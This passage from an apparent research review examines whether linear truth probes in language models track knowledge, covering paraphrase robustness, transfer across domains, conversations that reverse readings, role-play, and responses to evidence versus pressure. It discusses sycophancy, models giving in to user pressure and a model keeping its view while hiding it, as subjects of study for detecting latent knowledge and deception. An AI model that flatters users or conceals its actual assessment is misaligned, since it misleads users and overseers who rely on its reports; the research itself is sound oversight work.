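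In another test relevant to readings from middle layers, Shi and colleagues copied the last token's vector from a run on the original question into a run on a changed version of it. In the last quarter of the layers, this restored the right answer 87% of the time, compared with 7% when the vector came from a different question of the same type. Between 40% and 50% of the way through the layers, the rates were 38% and 36%, so the last token's vector seems to contribute little that is specific to the question at that depth.

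### Typos, word order and translation

A probe can fail on a new wording because the model represents the fact in a different place, or because the model no longer separates true from false at all. Retraining the probe on the new wording distinguishes the two. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) did this with more than 2,000 probes on ten models. They altered true and false statements by adding typos and stray punctuation, rearranging them into the word order used by Yoda in *Star Wars*, and translating them into French and Spanish. Then they trained and tested new probes on each altered set.

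To measure how unusual an altered statement was, they used its perplexity, which is high when the model finds each word hard to predict from the ones before it:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_1, \dots, u_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $u_1, \dots, u_N$ are the statement's tokens. A check on one family of models with public training data confirmed that perplexity tends to be higher for statements whose phrases appear less often in that data.

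On simple statements in their original form, linear probes, small neural networks and the model's own true-or-false judgement all reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 in Llama-3.1-8B. All three got worse as the statements' perplexity rose, and the model's own judgement got worse fastest. Performance declined in the same way on questions that the model answered correctly in an ordinary test. It held up well on sociology but not on world history, and the topics that seemed most familiar to the model were not the most robust. Translating the statements reduced performance more than their perplexity would predict.

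Because they retrained the probes, Haller and colleagues conclude that the knowledge itself is brittle. That seems too strong for the heavier distortions, since a person might fail to recognise "Canberra" through enough typos and still know the capital of Australia. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that some of their changes are unnatural, and that they had no reliable way to produce natural paraphrases unlike the training text. The brittleness under translation is harder to attribute to unnatural text, because the model predicted the French and Spanish sentences at least as well as the English ones.

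Without retraining, a probe can fail on much smaller changes. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) fitted an "honesty direction" on questions about common misconceptions, in models fine-tuned on wrong answers. The direction's AUROC was at least 0.9997 on the original kind of question and between 0.52 and 0.59 on 106 paraphrased ones. Replacing a few words reduced performance about as much as translating the questions into another language and back. The direction was probably detecting something about the original phrasing.

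Adding an instruction also changes the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues compared the bare statement "The city of Paris is in France." with the same statement after "Is the following correct?". For simple facts, the two truth directions were almost at right angles. But directions from differently worded instructions were closely aligned, so the presence of an instruction to judge the statement mattered more than its wording. A probe trained on bare statements may therefore use the wrong direction when applied in a chat, even if the model represents the fact equally well in both settings.

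### From one subject to another

Results conflict on whether probes transfer to new subjects. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes failed on tasks unlike their training data and that combining several probes did not help, and concluded that models have several incompatible representations of truth. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple factual statements generally beat probes trained on exam questions, even when tested on exam questions.

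The choice of training subject explains part of the disagreement. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), probes trained on definitions of words transferred well to city locations and medicine, while probes trained on city locations transferred less well. The definitions cover many topics, but statements about cities differ mainly in the names. Difficulty also matters. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on whether two cities are in a given country scored 0.57 on statements that required counting cities in a list of five. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the representations contained information that the first probe missed.

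Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both sides are partly right. They trained probes on five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others, but all of them did little better than chance, at about 0.55, on two kinds of lying. In one, the model changed its answer to a science question to agree with the user. In the other, the model was prompted to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement counted as the lie. The result on this second test fits neither a probe that tracks literal truth, which should have scored close to 0, nor one that tracks whether the model is doing as expected, which should have scored close to 1.

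Yet a probe trained on all the datasets together worked on all of them. So a general direction exists, and training on one subject simply fails to find it. Ying and colleagues also found a better way to predict transfer than the ordinary angle between two directions. Their measure gives more weight to dimensions in which the activations actually vary:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

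Here $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the directions and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations. This measure predicted 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Two directions can be nearly at right angles and still classify statements alike when they differ mostly in dimensions along which the activations hardly vary. Claims that truth directions are unrelated therefore need evidence from transfer as well as from the angles between them.

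Joint training is of limited use for finding latent knowledge because it required labelled examples from every domain, including each kind of lying, and nobody has labels for the questions that overseers can't answer. A general direction may also be a blend of narrower ones. When Ying and colleagues pushed activations in the smaller Llama-3.1-8B along the general direction, the model's preference for correct answers fell slightly, whereas pushing along most of the narrower directions raised it.

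### Conversations that reverse a reading

The changes described so far alter a single statement. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the question the same and changed the conversation before it.

They wrote yes/no questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and balanced them so that "yes" and "no" were equally often correct. They gave Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, each question with "Yes" as the answer and again with "No", and recorded the vector at the answer token. A linear probe trained on these vectors learned a factuality direction. For a question $q_i$ with correct answer $a_i^+$ and incorrect answer $a_i^-$, let $\phi$ be the probe's score. The margin over a set of questions $Q$ is

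$$\text{margin} = \sum_{q_i \in Q} \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big]$$

If the probe gives "No" a score of 2 on the question about sound and "Yes" a score of −1, that question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores are swapped, it subtracts 3. A negative margin means the probe rates the wrong answers as more factual overall. Because the margin is a sum, a few large errors can outweigh many small successes.

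The first test was a prompt announcing that it was "opposite day", followed by two questions with absurd answers. The announcement alone weakened the separation between right and wrong answers, and adding the examples reversed it. A similar direction for ethics also reversed. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their direction tracked which answer was appropriate at that point in the conversation, which is normally the true one. So they fitted a new direction on questions both with and without the opposite-day prompt, always labelling answers by what is true, so that the direction could match the labels only if the prompt did not affect it.

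They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. In one, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Readings for general science questions stayed roughly steady throughout, but readings for questions on the conversation's own topic inverted, so the refitted direction rated false answers as factual. The reversal appeared roughly a third of the way through the model, at about the depth where factuality could first be read reliably, and lasted through the later layers. The middle layers therefore did not hold an earlier answer unaffected by the conversation.

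Gemma's readings shifted similarly when the model itself took part in the consciousness conversation. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. When the researchers extended the chakras conversation with an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier claims, the readings moved back toward the truth but did not fully recover.

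Stories changed the readings much less than the conversations did. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed them, and a story about a language model becoming conscious changed them somewhat more. Among the smaller Gemma models, the 12-billion-parameter one showed a similar but weaker reversal, and the 4-billion-parameter one showed little change. The smallest model may make less use of its context, so its stable readings are not evidence of firmer knowledge.

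Contrast-Consistent Search, an unsupervised method that finds a direction by requiring the readings for "yes" and "no" to be consistent, did no better. It often scored at or below chance on questions about a conversation's topic, and after a conversation it sometimes failed on general facts too.

### Gemma's answers

Lampinen and colleagues separately measured how often Gemma's own answers were correct:

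| Questions | No context | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| What the model is | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The model's answers and the probe's readings both went wrong on each conversation's topic. The probe therefore found no correct answer hidden behind a false one, as a detector of latent knowledge would have to. The opposite-day result looks more promising, because the researchers trained the second direction to pick out true answers that the model was no longer giving. But the result is also limited, because they knew how the prompt would distort the answers and could correct for it in training. The direction failed on the two conversations, which it had not been trained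 on.

### Steering in opposite directions

The same intervention can also have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction, using the token just before the answer, to predict whether the correct answer was "yes". Pushing the activations along this direction made the model more likely to answer "yes" when the prompt contained no conversation, but more likely to answer "no" after the chakras conversation. The consciousness conversation caused no such reversal, so an intervention that works in one long conversation may not work in another.

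This test doesn't show that the model uses the factuality readings, since those were taken at a different position, after the answer. Lampinen and colleagues note that they tried few conversations and concepts, that they did not identify the mechanism, and that asking the question might itself change the role the model is playing. The labels for the consciousness questions assume that "Do you experience qualia?" (conscious sensations) has a known answer, so the chakras conversation gives cleaner evidence.

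### Was it ever a belief?

Two interpretations fit these reversals. The first is that the direction encoded something that usually goes with truth, such as which answer fits the situation, rather than belief, and the two stopped matching during the conversation. The opposite day test showed that the first direction had this problem, and refitting removed only the one confusion the researchers had thought of.

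*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) gives an example of such a substitute. Tran trained a probe on the correctness of a model's first answers, then applied it unchanged after the user replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading rose when the model corrected a mistake, as a reading of truth should, but on 79 of 80 questions it also rose when the model repeated a mistake after the user merely asked again. Tran concludes that the reading follows the answer the model keeps. This pattern had some support in Llama-3-8B but did not hold up on new questions in four other models, so it can't be a general account of truth probes.

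On the second interpretation, the model represents what is true for the role it is playing. Lampinen and colleagues favour this view. Their best evidence is the argument between two models, since the model's own beliefs would hardly reverse with every turn. This view also explains why fiction had little effect, because a person can write a story about people living in the sun without speaking as one of them.

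Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play historical figures such as Darwin, then applied truth probes to falsehoods the figure would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible "aether". Prompting a model to play the figure changed its answers but barely changed the probe scores. The probes scored these falsehoods as slightly more true than ones the figure would have rejected, but still classified them as false.

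Training could also change how the model represented false statements internally. These changes were measured on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Training Llama-3.3-70B to answer in character as a figure raised the score of that figure's false beliefs by only 0.05. Training it on bad medical advice, which can make a model broadly malicious, raised the score of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. When challenged, the model trained to answer in character defended its false claims 14% of the time, while the model trained on bad medical advice did so 56% of the time.

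Playing a role doesn't always change what a probe reads as true. Perhaps a model treats an assigned character as pretence but treats a conversation as its own once it has made claims in it. The scripted argument doesn't fit this explanation well, because it was also role-play and the probe's readings did change. The two studies used different models, prompts and probes, and nobody has tested both kinds of role-play on the same model with the same probe.

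### Why models have truth directions at all

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives some help in choosing between these interpretations. It proposes that models learn truth directions because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones. In a collection of news articles, about 2% of the events that annotators had marked with certainty had not happened. Two such events appeared in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. A model that detects one false statement can therefore predict the rest of the text slightly better.

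They tested the idea on a tiny transformer. Each training text contained two subjects, $x$ and $x'$, followed by their attributes, $y$ and $y'$, as in "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". With probability $\rho$ both attributes were correct, and otherwise both were random. A model that has memorised the facts but ignores whether the first one was correct should give the correct second attribute the probability

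$$P(\text{correct } y') = \rho + \frac{1-\rho}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible attributes. If the model uses the first fact to work out which kind of text it is reading, its average prediction error falls. With many possible attributes, the saving approaches

$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits per prediction. When nine texts in ten are true, that is 0.47 bits.

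In a version with 99% true texts, the network memorised the facts within about 1,000 training steps, but a truth direction appeared only after about 7,500. It worked by combining the memorised attribute with the one in the text. The two largely cancelled if they matched, so a true statement left a shorter vector. Rescaling that vector to standard length sharpened the network's prediction for the next subject. After a false statement, the remaining mismatch made the prediction less sharp.

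Llama-3-8B behaved as expected. The correct answer was about 4.5 times less likely when a factual sentence followed false sentences than when it followed true ones. Moving the activations from "false" toward "true" raised its probability again. Ravfogel and colleagues present this as one way truth directions can arise, and probably not the only one.

If they are right, a truth direction is more than an accident of how researchers chose their examples, which counts against the bluntest version of the first interpretation. But the direction is there because it helps the model predict text. In their model, "true" means matching the most common association in training, so a popular myth would count as true. The model also uses the result to estimate how reliable its source is, so it is unsurprising that a conversation can alter what follows.

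The simple model doesn't predict Gemma's results. If the chakras conversation had merely marked its speaker as unreliable, readings on general facts should have weakened too, but they stayed roughly steady. False answers in the simple model are also random, so a false context should blur the distinction between right and wrong answers, not reverse it. Real speakers make more systematic errors. Someone who believes in chakras will usually get the speed of sound right and will make predictable claims about energy. A model that learned such patterns could keep its readings on general facts steady while reversing those on one topic, as the role interpretation requires. Ravfogel and colleagues trained their networks on one kind of fact at a time, so their experiments don't test this possibility.

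### Robust for the wrong reason

A reading can pass every test in this section because it reflects a prior that does not change with context. Suppose a probe responds only to how often "Canberra" and "Australia" occur together. It could give 0.9 for all five paraphrases, for a French translation and after an hour-long conversation about chakras. The Sydney column would not expose this problem if Sydney appears with Australia less often than Canberra does in the model's training data.

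The tests assume that changes to the prompt have no bearing on the truth, but in conversations they often do. A user who argues well about machine consciousness may give a model a reason to change its view, so a change in the reading isn't always a fault. Robustness therefore counts as evidence of knowledge only if the same reading also changes when the prompt contains real evidence.

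## Response to evidence for and against a claim

Adding evidence to the prompt is the most direct way to tell knowledge from a context-insensitive prior, since only knowledge should respond to the evidence. This test is a practical proxy for Nozick's sensitivity condition.

### Evidence, irrelevant text and pressure

Text placed before a claim may bear on its truth, have nothing to do with it, or push the model toward an answer without giving a reason. Pressure of this last kind includes a user's demands and instructions to answer falsely. The ideal response differs in each case:

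| Text before the Canberra claim | Ideal reading | Reading from a fixed prior |
|---|---|---|
| A credible report that the government has moved to Melbourne | Falls, by an amount that depends on how credible the report is | Stays at 0.9 |
| A description of a library | Stays at 0.9 | Stays at 0.9 |
| "I'm your manager. Say it isn't Canberra." | Stays at 0.9, whatever the model outputs | Stays at 0.9 |

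A fixed prior gives the ideal response in two of the three rows, so only the evidence row can reveal it. The permuted labels that Halawi and colleagues used count as pressure, because wrong labels on other items are not evidence about the new item.

Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, define the two requirements for a model's outputs, and the definitions work equally well for a reading $r$. Let $C$ and $C'$ be contexts that support opposite answers to a question $Q$, and let $P$ be some form of pressure. Then

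$$r(P, C, Q) = r(\varnothing, C, Q) \qquad \text{(pressure independence)}$$

$$r(P, C, Q) \neq r(P, C', Q) \qquad \text{(evidence responsiveness)}$$

where $\varnothing$ means no pressure. In their example, a user who explains how a drug moves through the body is supplying evidence, and one who says "As a doctor, you should agree with me" is applying pressure. The line is less clean than this suggests, because a doctor's opinion about a drug is some evidence even without an explanation. A small change after such a remark isn't always a fault.

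The second condition is also weak, since a reading that moved in the wrong direction would satisfy it. Bayes' rule gives both the direction and the size of the ideal change. Suppose a claim $H$ starts at 0.5 and the evidence $E$ is four times likelier if the claim is true, say 0.8 against 0.2. Then

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.8$$

The same calculation is simpler in odds, where the evidence multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 1 by four. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. Equally strong evidence against the claim would have lowered the original probability from 0.5 to 0.2.

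### Premises and hypotheses

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested how probes respond to evidence at every layer of four models: Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and OLMo 7B with and without instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions). Each prompt contained one or more premises followed by a hypothesis that they either supported or contradicted.

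The prompts came from two datasets. SNLI describes pictures that the model can't see. A premise might be that four children are playing in water, and the hypothesis that they are wet. EntailmentBank uses school science questions. One question is whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. The premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in its winter, which supports the answer "December" and contradicts "June".

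Every premise and hypothesis ended with the word "correct" or "incorrect", so the researchers could affirm or deny a premise by changing one word. They trained several kinds of probe, including logistic regression, on hypotheses without premises and then separately on hypotheses with affirmed premises. To measure how far a premise moved the reading, they defined the premise effect

$$PE = p(h; q^+) - p(h)$$

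where $p(h)$ is the reading for the hypothesis alone and $p(h; q^+)$ is the reading after an affirmed premise. The effect should be positive for supporting premises and negative for contradicting ones, and a separate score adds up the effects that go the wrong way. Four further scores measure inconsistency as a multiple of the premise effect:

| Score | Formula | What it penalises |
|---|---|---|
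| E1 | $\lvert p(h;\tilde q) - p(h)\rvert \,/\, \lvert PE\rvert$ | Any change after a premise made of random letters, $\tilde q$ |
| E2 | $\lvert p(h;q') - p(h)\rvert \,/\, \lvert PE\rvert$ | Any change after an unrelated premise, $q'$ |
| E3 | $\max\{(p(h;q^-) - p(h))\,/\,PE,\ 0\}$ | A denied premise, $q^-$, moving the reading the same way as an affirmed one |
| E4 | $\lvert p(h;q^-) - p(h;q^+)\rvert \,/\, \lvert PE\rvert$ | Any difference between affirming and denying the premise |

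E3 stays at zero if a model relies on the prompt and so treats a denied premise as false. E4 stays at zero if the model instead relies on its own estimate of whether the premise is true, regardless of whether the prompt affirms or denies it. Because these policies conflict, E3 and E4 cannot both be zero, and their lowest possible sum is 1.

For Llama 2 7B on EntailmentBank, the most accurate logistic probes and the model's own output gave these average results:

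| | Probe trained without premises (layer 16) | Probe trained with premises (layer 18) | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting premise affirmed | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Supporting premise denied | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| No premise | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Contradicting premise denied | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Contradicting premise affirmed | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| E1 (random letters) | 1.04 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
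| E2 (unrelated premise) | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.90 |

The first probe had never encountered a premise in training, yet a supporting premise raised its average reading from 0.50 to 0.78 and a contradicting one lowered it to 0.24. A fixed prior would have stayed at 0.50. (That figure averages over right and wrong answers, so it doesn't mean that the model was undecided about each one.)

The error scores make this result much less reassuring. An E1 of 1.04 means that a sentence of random letters moved the reading about as far as a relevant premise did, and an unrelated sentence moved it nearly as far. These shifts go in both directions and partly cancel, so the averages can look sensible while individual readings are unreliable. If a researcher added the Melbourne report and the Canberra reading fell, any added sentence might have had the same effect. The test therefore needs a control sentence of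 the same length and form as the report.

Training with premises halved E1 and cut E2 by about a third. Some of this improvement comes from dividing the errors by the average effect of a supporting premise, which grew from 0.28 to 0.42. Using a larger model didn't reduce the errors. In Llama 2 13B, the best logistic probe trained without premises had an E1 of 1.80 and an E2 of 1.45.

The probes' scores also rose after premises that the prompt denied. When the prompt labelled a supporting premise "incorrect", the first probe still gave 0.59, higher than with no premise at all. On the picture descriptions, the best logistic probe trained with premises gave supported hypotheses 0.90 after an affirmed description and 0.81 after a denied one. Some increase is defensible, because a description of children playing in water can be wrong in one detail and still right about the water. But an increase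 this large suggests that the probe partly measures how well sentences fit together, since "The children are wet" follows naturally from that description even when it is marked as false. Sturgeon and colleagues warn that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

After instruction tuning, labels affirming or denying a premise made a larger difference in OLMo's later layers than they had in the original model. Schouten and colleagues suggest that this training makes a model more likely to represent as true whatever the prompt asserts, even when that conflicts with the model's own evaluation. If so, a reading from an instruction-tuned model could follow the Melbourne report simply because the report appeared in the prompt.

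### No layer ignored the premises

If middle layers hold an answer from before the context took effect, readings from some layer should beat chance and stay the same when premises are added. But Schouten and colleagues found that, on EntailmentBank, adding premises changed the readings from every layer where they beat chance.

This counts against the simplest version of the early-prior account, in which the middle-layer answer for Canberra is right because the context has not reached that layer at all. It doesn't refute a weaker version, in which the layer has taken in only part of the context. A plain sentence about the topic may affect earlier layers than a pattern of wrong labels spread over 40 examples does. Premise sensitivity is also an imprecise measure, because random letters changed the readings too. A layer that reacts to any added text would count as sensitive even if it didn't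 use the premise's content.

One unsupervised probe trained without premises reached 63% accuracy on SNLI while showing no sensitivity to premises. Its readings reflected a prior based on the hypotheses alone, not the evidence in the premises. This was possible because the wording of SNLI's hypotheses gives away some of the answers, a known flaw of the dataset.

### Changing a premise inside the model

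A supporting premise could raise the probe's reading for a hypothesis even if the model does not represent the premise as true. To test this, Schouten and colleagues changed the premise's internal representation without changing the text. They ran Llama 2 13B on EntailmentBank prompts with affirmed premises. In layers 8 to 14, they shifted the vectors at the word "correct" after each premise and at the full stop toward "false" along the probe's direction. They shifted each vector by the distance between the average vectors for true and false statements. They then measured the hypothesis along the same direction.

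Readings for supported hypotheses fell and readings for contradicted ones rose. General damage to the model can't explain this result, because the two groups moved in opposite directions and both directions were correct. A premise's position along the truth direction therefore has some effect on the position of a related hypothesis.

The effect was small. The largest change was a fall of about ten percentage points for supported hypotheses. In the same model, supporting premises in the text raised the average readings of probes trained with premises by about 35 to 40 points. The words of the premise were still in the prompt, and later tokens could draw on them directly. Pushing the vector at "correct" toward "false" might also act like changing the word to "incorrect", in which case the model would be responding to a label and not to whether it represents the premise as true.

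### How context rotates the truth direction

A reading can also change because the truth direction itself has moved. *How Context Shapes Truth* measured this in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, using fact-checks, film plots, legal texts and general questions. For each statement, the researchers instructed the model once to support it and once to refute it. They subtracted the activations for the false completion from those for the true one to get a truth vector $v$, and did this with and without a relevant context. The angle between the two vectors is

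$$\theta = \arccos\left(\frac{v_{\text{context}} \cdot v_{\text{no context}}}{\lVert v_{\text{context}}\rVert\,\lVert v_{\text{no context}}\rVert}\right)$$

The vectors were nearly at right angles in early layers, though this may mean little because probes there could barely distinguish true statements from false ones. The angle between the vectors shrank in the middle layers, then either levelled off or grew again in later ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, it began to shrink around layer 9 and was smallest near layer 15. The angle never reached zero, so a probe trained on bare statements is always somewhat misaligned when the prompt contains a context, though the misalignment is smallest in the middle layers.

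The rotation also depended on whether the context agreed with what the model had learned in training. In the last layer of Llama, contexts written to contradict stored knowledge turned the truth vector 13 to 22 degrees further than five kinds of random text did. Contexts that agreed with stored knowledge mostly turned the vector less than random text did. A system that responds to evidence might well behave like this, because it has no reason to revise what the evidence supports. Legal documents were an exception, since random text often turned Llama's vector further than the relevant document did. The researchers suggest that the models struggled to extract useful information from such dense writing.

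In smaller models, by contrast, relevant text tended to lengthen the truth vectors, which separated true statements from false ones more widely, but it rotated them no more than random text did. Neither length nor rotation consistently predicted changes in the model's output probabilities. Rotation also doesn't show whether the model now finds a statement more or less likely. A lower probe reading in the Canberra example could therefore mean only that the truth direction has rotated away from the probe. A researcher could check this by retraining the probe on statements with contexts.

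### Context as accumulating evidence

Bayes' rule makes a further prediction about many pieces of evidence. On a scale of log odds, each independent piece adds a fixed amount, so a belief that starts very low should hardly seem to move at first, then rise steeply and level off near 1. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* found this S-shaped curve when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct saw up to 128 examples of a persona's answers, such as those of a psychopath. The researchers modelled the log odds that the model would answer in character as

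$$\log o = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + a \cdot m$$

Here $b$ is the log prior odds, $N$ is the number of examples, $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence, and $\alpha$ makes later examples count for less. The last term describes steering, which adds a vector of size $m$ to the activations and shifts the prior by the same amount for every prompt. The formula predicted the model's probabilities on held-out data with a correlation of 0.98.

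Setting the log odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the model becomes more likely than not to adopt the persona:

$$N^* = \left(-\frac{a m + b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

With invented values of $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and no steering, the probability is 0.2% with no examples, 5% after nine, 50% after $N^* = 36$ and 88% after 64. A researcher who stopped at nine might wrongly conclude that the context has no effect, because the model's strong prior still keeps the probability low. So a reading that doesn't change after one piece of evidence isn't necessarily fixed.

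The formula describes average outputs and has parameters fitted to the data, and answering in character is different from believing a fact. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found a similar tendency for ordinary propositions when it compared changes in models' degrees of belief with the changes that Bayes' rule required. It reports that agreement rose with model size, with a correlation of 0.91, but that every model changed its beliefs by too little.

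Internal readings may follow the evidence better than a model's statements do. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) tracked what models inferred about their opponents' strategies in games. In early rounds, the models' internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than their stated beliefs did. The updating got worse as the games went on, so a probe that responds properly to one report may not do so late in a long conversation.

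### Telling evidence from pressure

In conversation, evidence and pressure often occur together and favour the same answer. To separate them, Guo and Cui (2026) wrote four versions of each of the 36 scenarios in *BeliefScope*: with evidence, pressure, both, or neither. For the claim that a patient should receive antibiotics, the evidence might be a test result and the pressure might be a relative's demand. The versions without evidence kept a similar cue that was irrelevant to the claim, and those without pressure still mentioned the person but had them ask for nothing.

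Let $\tau(a, b)$ be the chance that the response in version $a$ is closer to the favoured conclusion than the response in version $b$, minus the chance of the reverse. With subscripts marking whether evidence $E$ or pressure $P$ is present (1) or absent (0), the effect of evidence is

$$\text{Evidence effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tau(E_1P_0,\, E_0P_0) + \tau(E_1P_1,\, E_0P_1)\big]$$

The effect of pressure is measured in the same way, with the roles of evidence and pressure exchanged. When Qwen3-8B had to choose between opposing the claim, supporting it and being uncertain, evidence had an effect of 0.35 and pressure 0.12. When it recommended an action, evidence had almost no effect (−0.04) and pressure had an effect of 0.18. In the same scenarios, the model thus followed the evidence in its judgements and the pressure in its recommendations. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes moved against the pressure,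 and its probability estimates shifted 8.6 points away from the requested conclusion on average. Those estimates still depended on the pressure as much as if the model had given in, although such a shift can look like resistance.

Guo and Cui simulated one system whose judgement changed under pressure and another that mostly kept its judgement but changed its expressed answer. The two looked the same from their outputs alone, and telling them apart required a measurement taken before the answer. A probe might provide that measurement. If pressure changed the output but not the probe's reading, while evidence changed both, this would be good evidence that the model had kept its view and hidden it.

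A probe might also detect the pressure itself. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) used activations from models that reason in writing before they answer to predict how strongly the models leaned toward a wrong answer suggested by the user. The predictions explained 74% of the variation in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 48% in the smallest model. A truth probe trained without such prompts could pick up part of this signal and falsely indicate that the model's belief had changed.

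Models can also give disagreement too much weight, even when it is some evidence against their answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), models answered a question, received advice from another model, and answered again. When they couldn't see their first answer and the advice contradicted it, they changed their answer up to 85% of the time. A reading of a model's internal representations that fell as readily after any contradiction would pass a test that checked only whether the reading changed.

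### Beliefs that drift as context accumulates

Long contexts change models' stated opinions even when nobody presents evidence on a particular claim. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views, had them debate or read, and asked again. GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted in 54.7% of cases after ten rounds of debate on moral dilemmas and safety questions, and in 72.7% when another model tried to persuade it with relevant information. After reading political books and documents of up to 80,000 words, Grok 4 shifted in 27.2% of cases and GPT-5 in 13.5%.

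The researchers then tested whether content about the topic of each political question caused the shifts. They blanked out the sentences in each text that were closest in meaning to the question. With conservative texts, Grok 4 originally shifted in 90% of the cases chosen for this test, and it still shifted in 83% to 90% with up to 200 sentences removed. Geng and colleagues conclude that the general framing of a text matters more than specific information on the topic. If so, most of this drift is closer to pressure than to a response to evidence. Their method can't establish this, though, because a book can argue for a political outlook without any sentence that resembles the question. Moral and political questions also have no agreed answer from which to calculate how much a reader's view should change.

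Geng and colleagues measured only statements and choices of action, so their results do not show whether anything like a belief changed inside the models. Lampinen and colleagues' reversals in Gemma suggest that internal readings can change too. However, *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) warns against assuming that a model held an earlier belief. It discusses a guessing game in which a model is supposed to keep a secret word in mind, but the word it seems to favour changes during the game. The model may never have settled on a word, and each reading may show only what it favours at that moment. To claim that evidence changed a belief about Canberra, a researcher therefore needs a stable reading from before the model was shown the evidence.

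### When a reading should barely move

A single false assertion is weak evidence against a well-established fact, so a rational reading should hardly change. Suppose a prompt asserts that Canberra is not the capital of Australia, and that this assertion is four times as likely to appear if it is true as if it is false. A belief that Canberra is the capital should then fall from 0.99 to only 0.96, or from 0.5 to 0.2. A small change could therefore come from a firm belief responding correctly or from a prior that hardly responds to evidence.

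On the log-odds scale, both beliefs should move by the same amount, about 1.4. Comparing log odds would solve the problem if probe scores were true probabilities. But researchers usually set a probe's scale by training or calibrating it on other statements, so a score of 0.9 may correspond to a belief much firmer than 90%.

EntailmentBank has the reverse problem, because a model that already knows New York is in the northern hemisphere gains no information from a premise that states it. A perfectly informed reasoner would therefore show almost no premise effect, and a large effect may mean only that the premise helped the model work out the answer. The picture descriptions avoid this problem because the model can't use stored knowledge to determine what is in a picture it has never seen.

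Invented facts have the same advantage. If a prompt describes the government of a country that doesn't exist, the model has no stored answer, and any informative reading must come from the prompt. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, used an extreme version of this design. They wrote simple random processes that switch between hidden states and emit letters, and gave models sequences of 20,000 letters. An ideal observer would keep a probability for each hidden state and revise it after every letter. With $\eta_t$ as the list of these probabilities and $T^{(x)}$ as the matrix of chances of emitting letter $x$ while moving from one state to another, the revision is

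$$\eta_{t+1} = \frac{\eta_t\, T^{(x)}}{\eta_t\, T^{(x)}\, \mathbf{1}}$$

where multiplying by $\mathbf{1}$, a column of ones, adds up the entries so that the new probabilities sum to one. Linear probes recovered these probabilities from the activations of six open models, explaining 83% to 99% of their variation at the best layer. Probes trained on shuffled probabilities failed. When the researchers replaced the represented probabilities with unrelated ones, the models' predictions got much worse. Models can therefore represent finely graded responses to evidence and use them. This was after at least 15,000 letters from one process, however, and it doesn't show that they treat a news report about Australia in the same way.

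Uncertain facts are better than invented ones for testing whether a particular stored answer is knowledge, because invented facts only test whether a model can use evidence. A researcher could choose real but obscure facts for which the probe's reading starts between 0.4 and 0.6, where evidence should have a large effect, or facts that could plausibly have changed since training, such as who runs a company. *BASIL* (2025) sets the expected change without assuming that the model starts from 0.5. It asks the model for the probabilities that go into Bayes' rule, uses them to calculate what the model's final belief should be, and compares the result with the final belief the model states. The comparison is only as good as the probabilities the model gives, and a researcher testing a probe would have to take the starting belief from the probe's reading.

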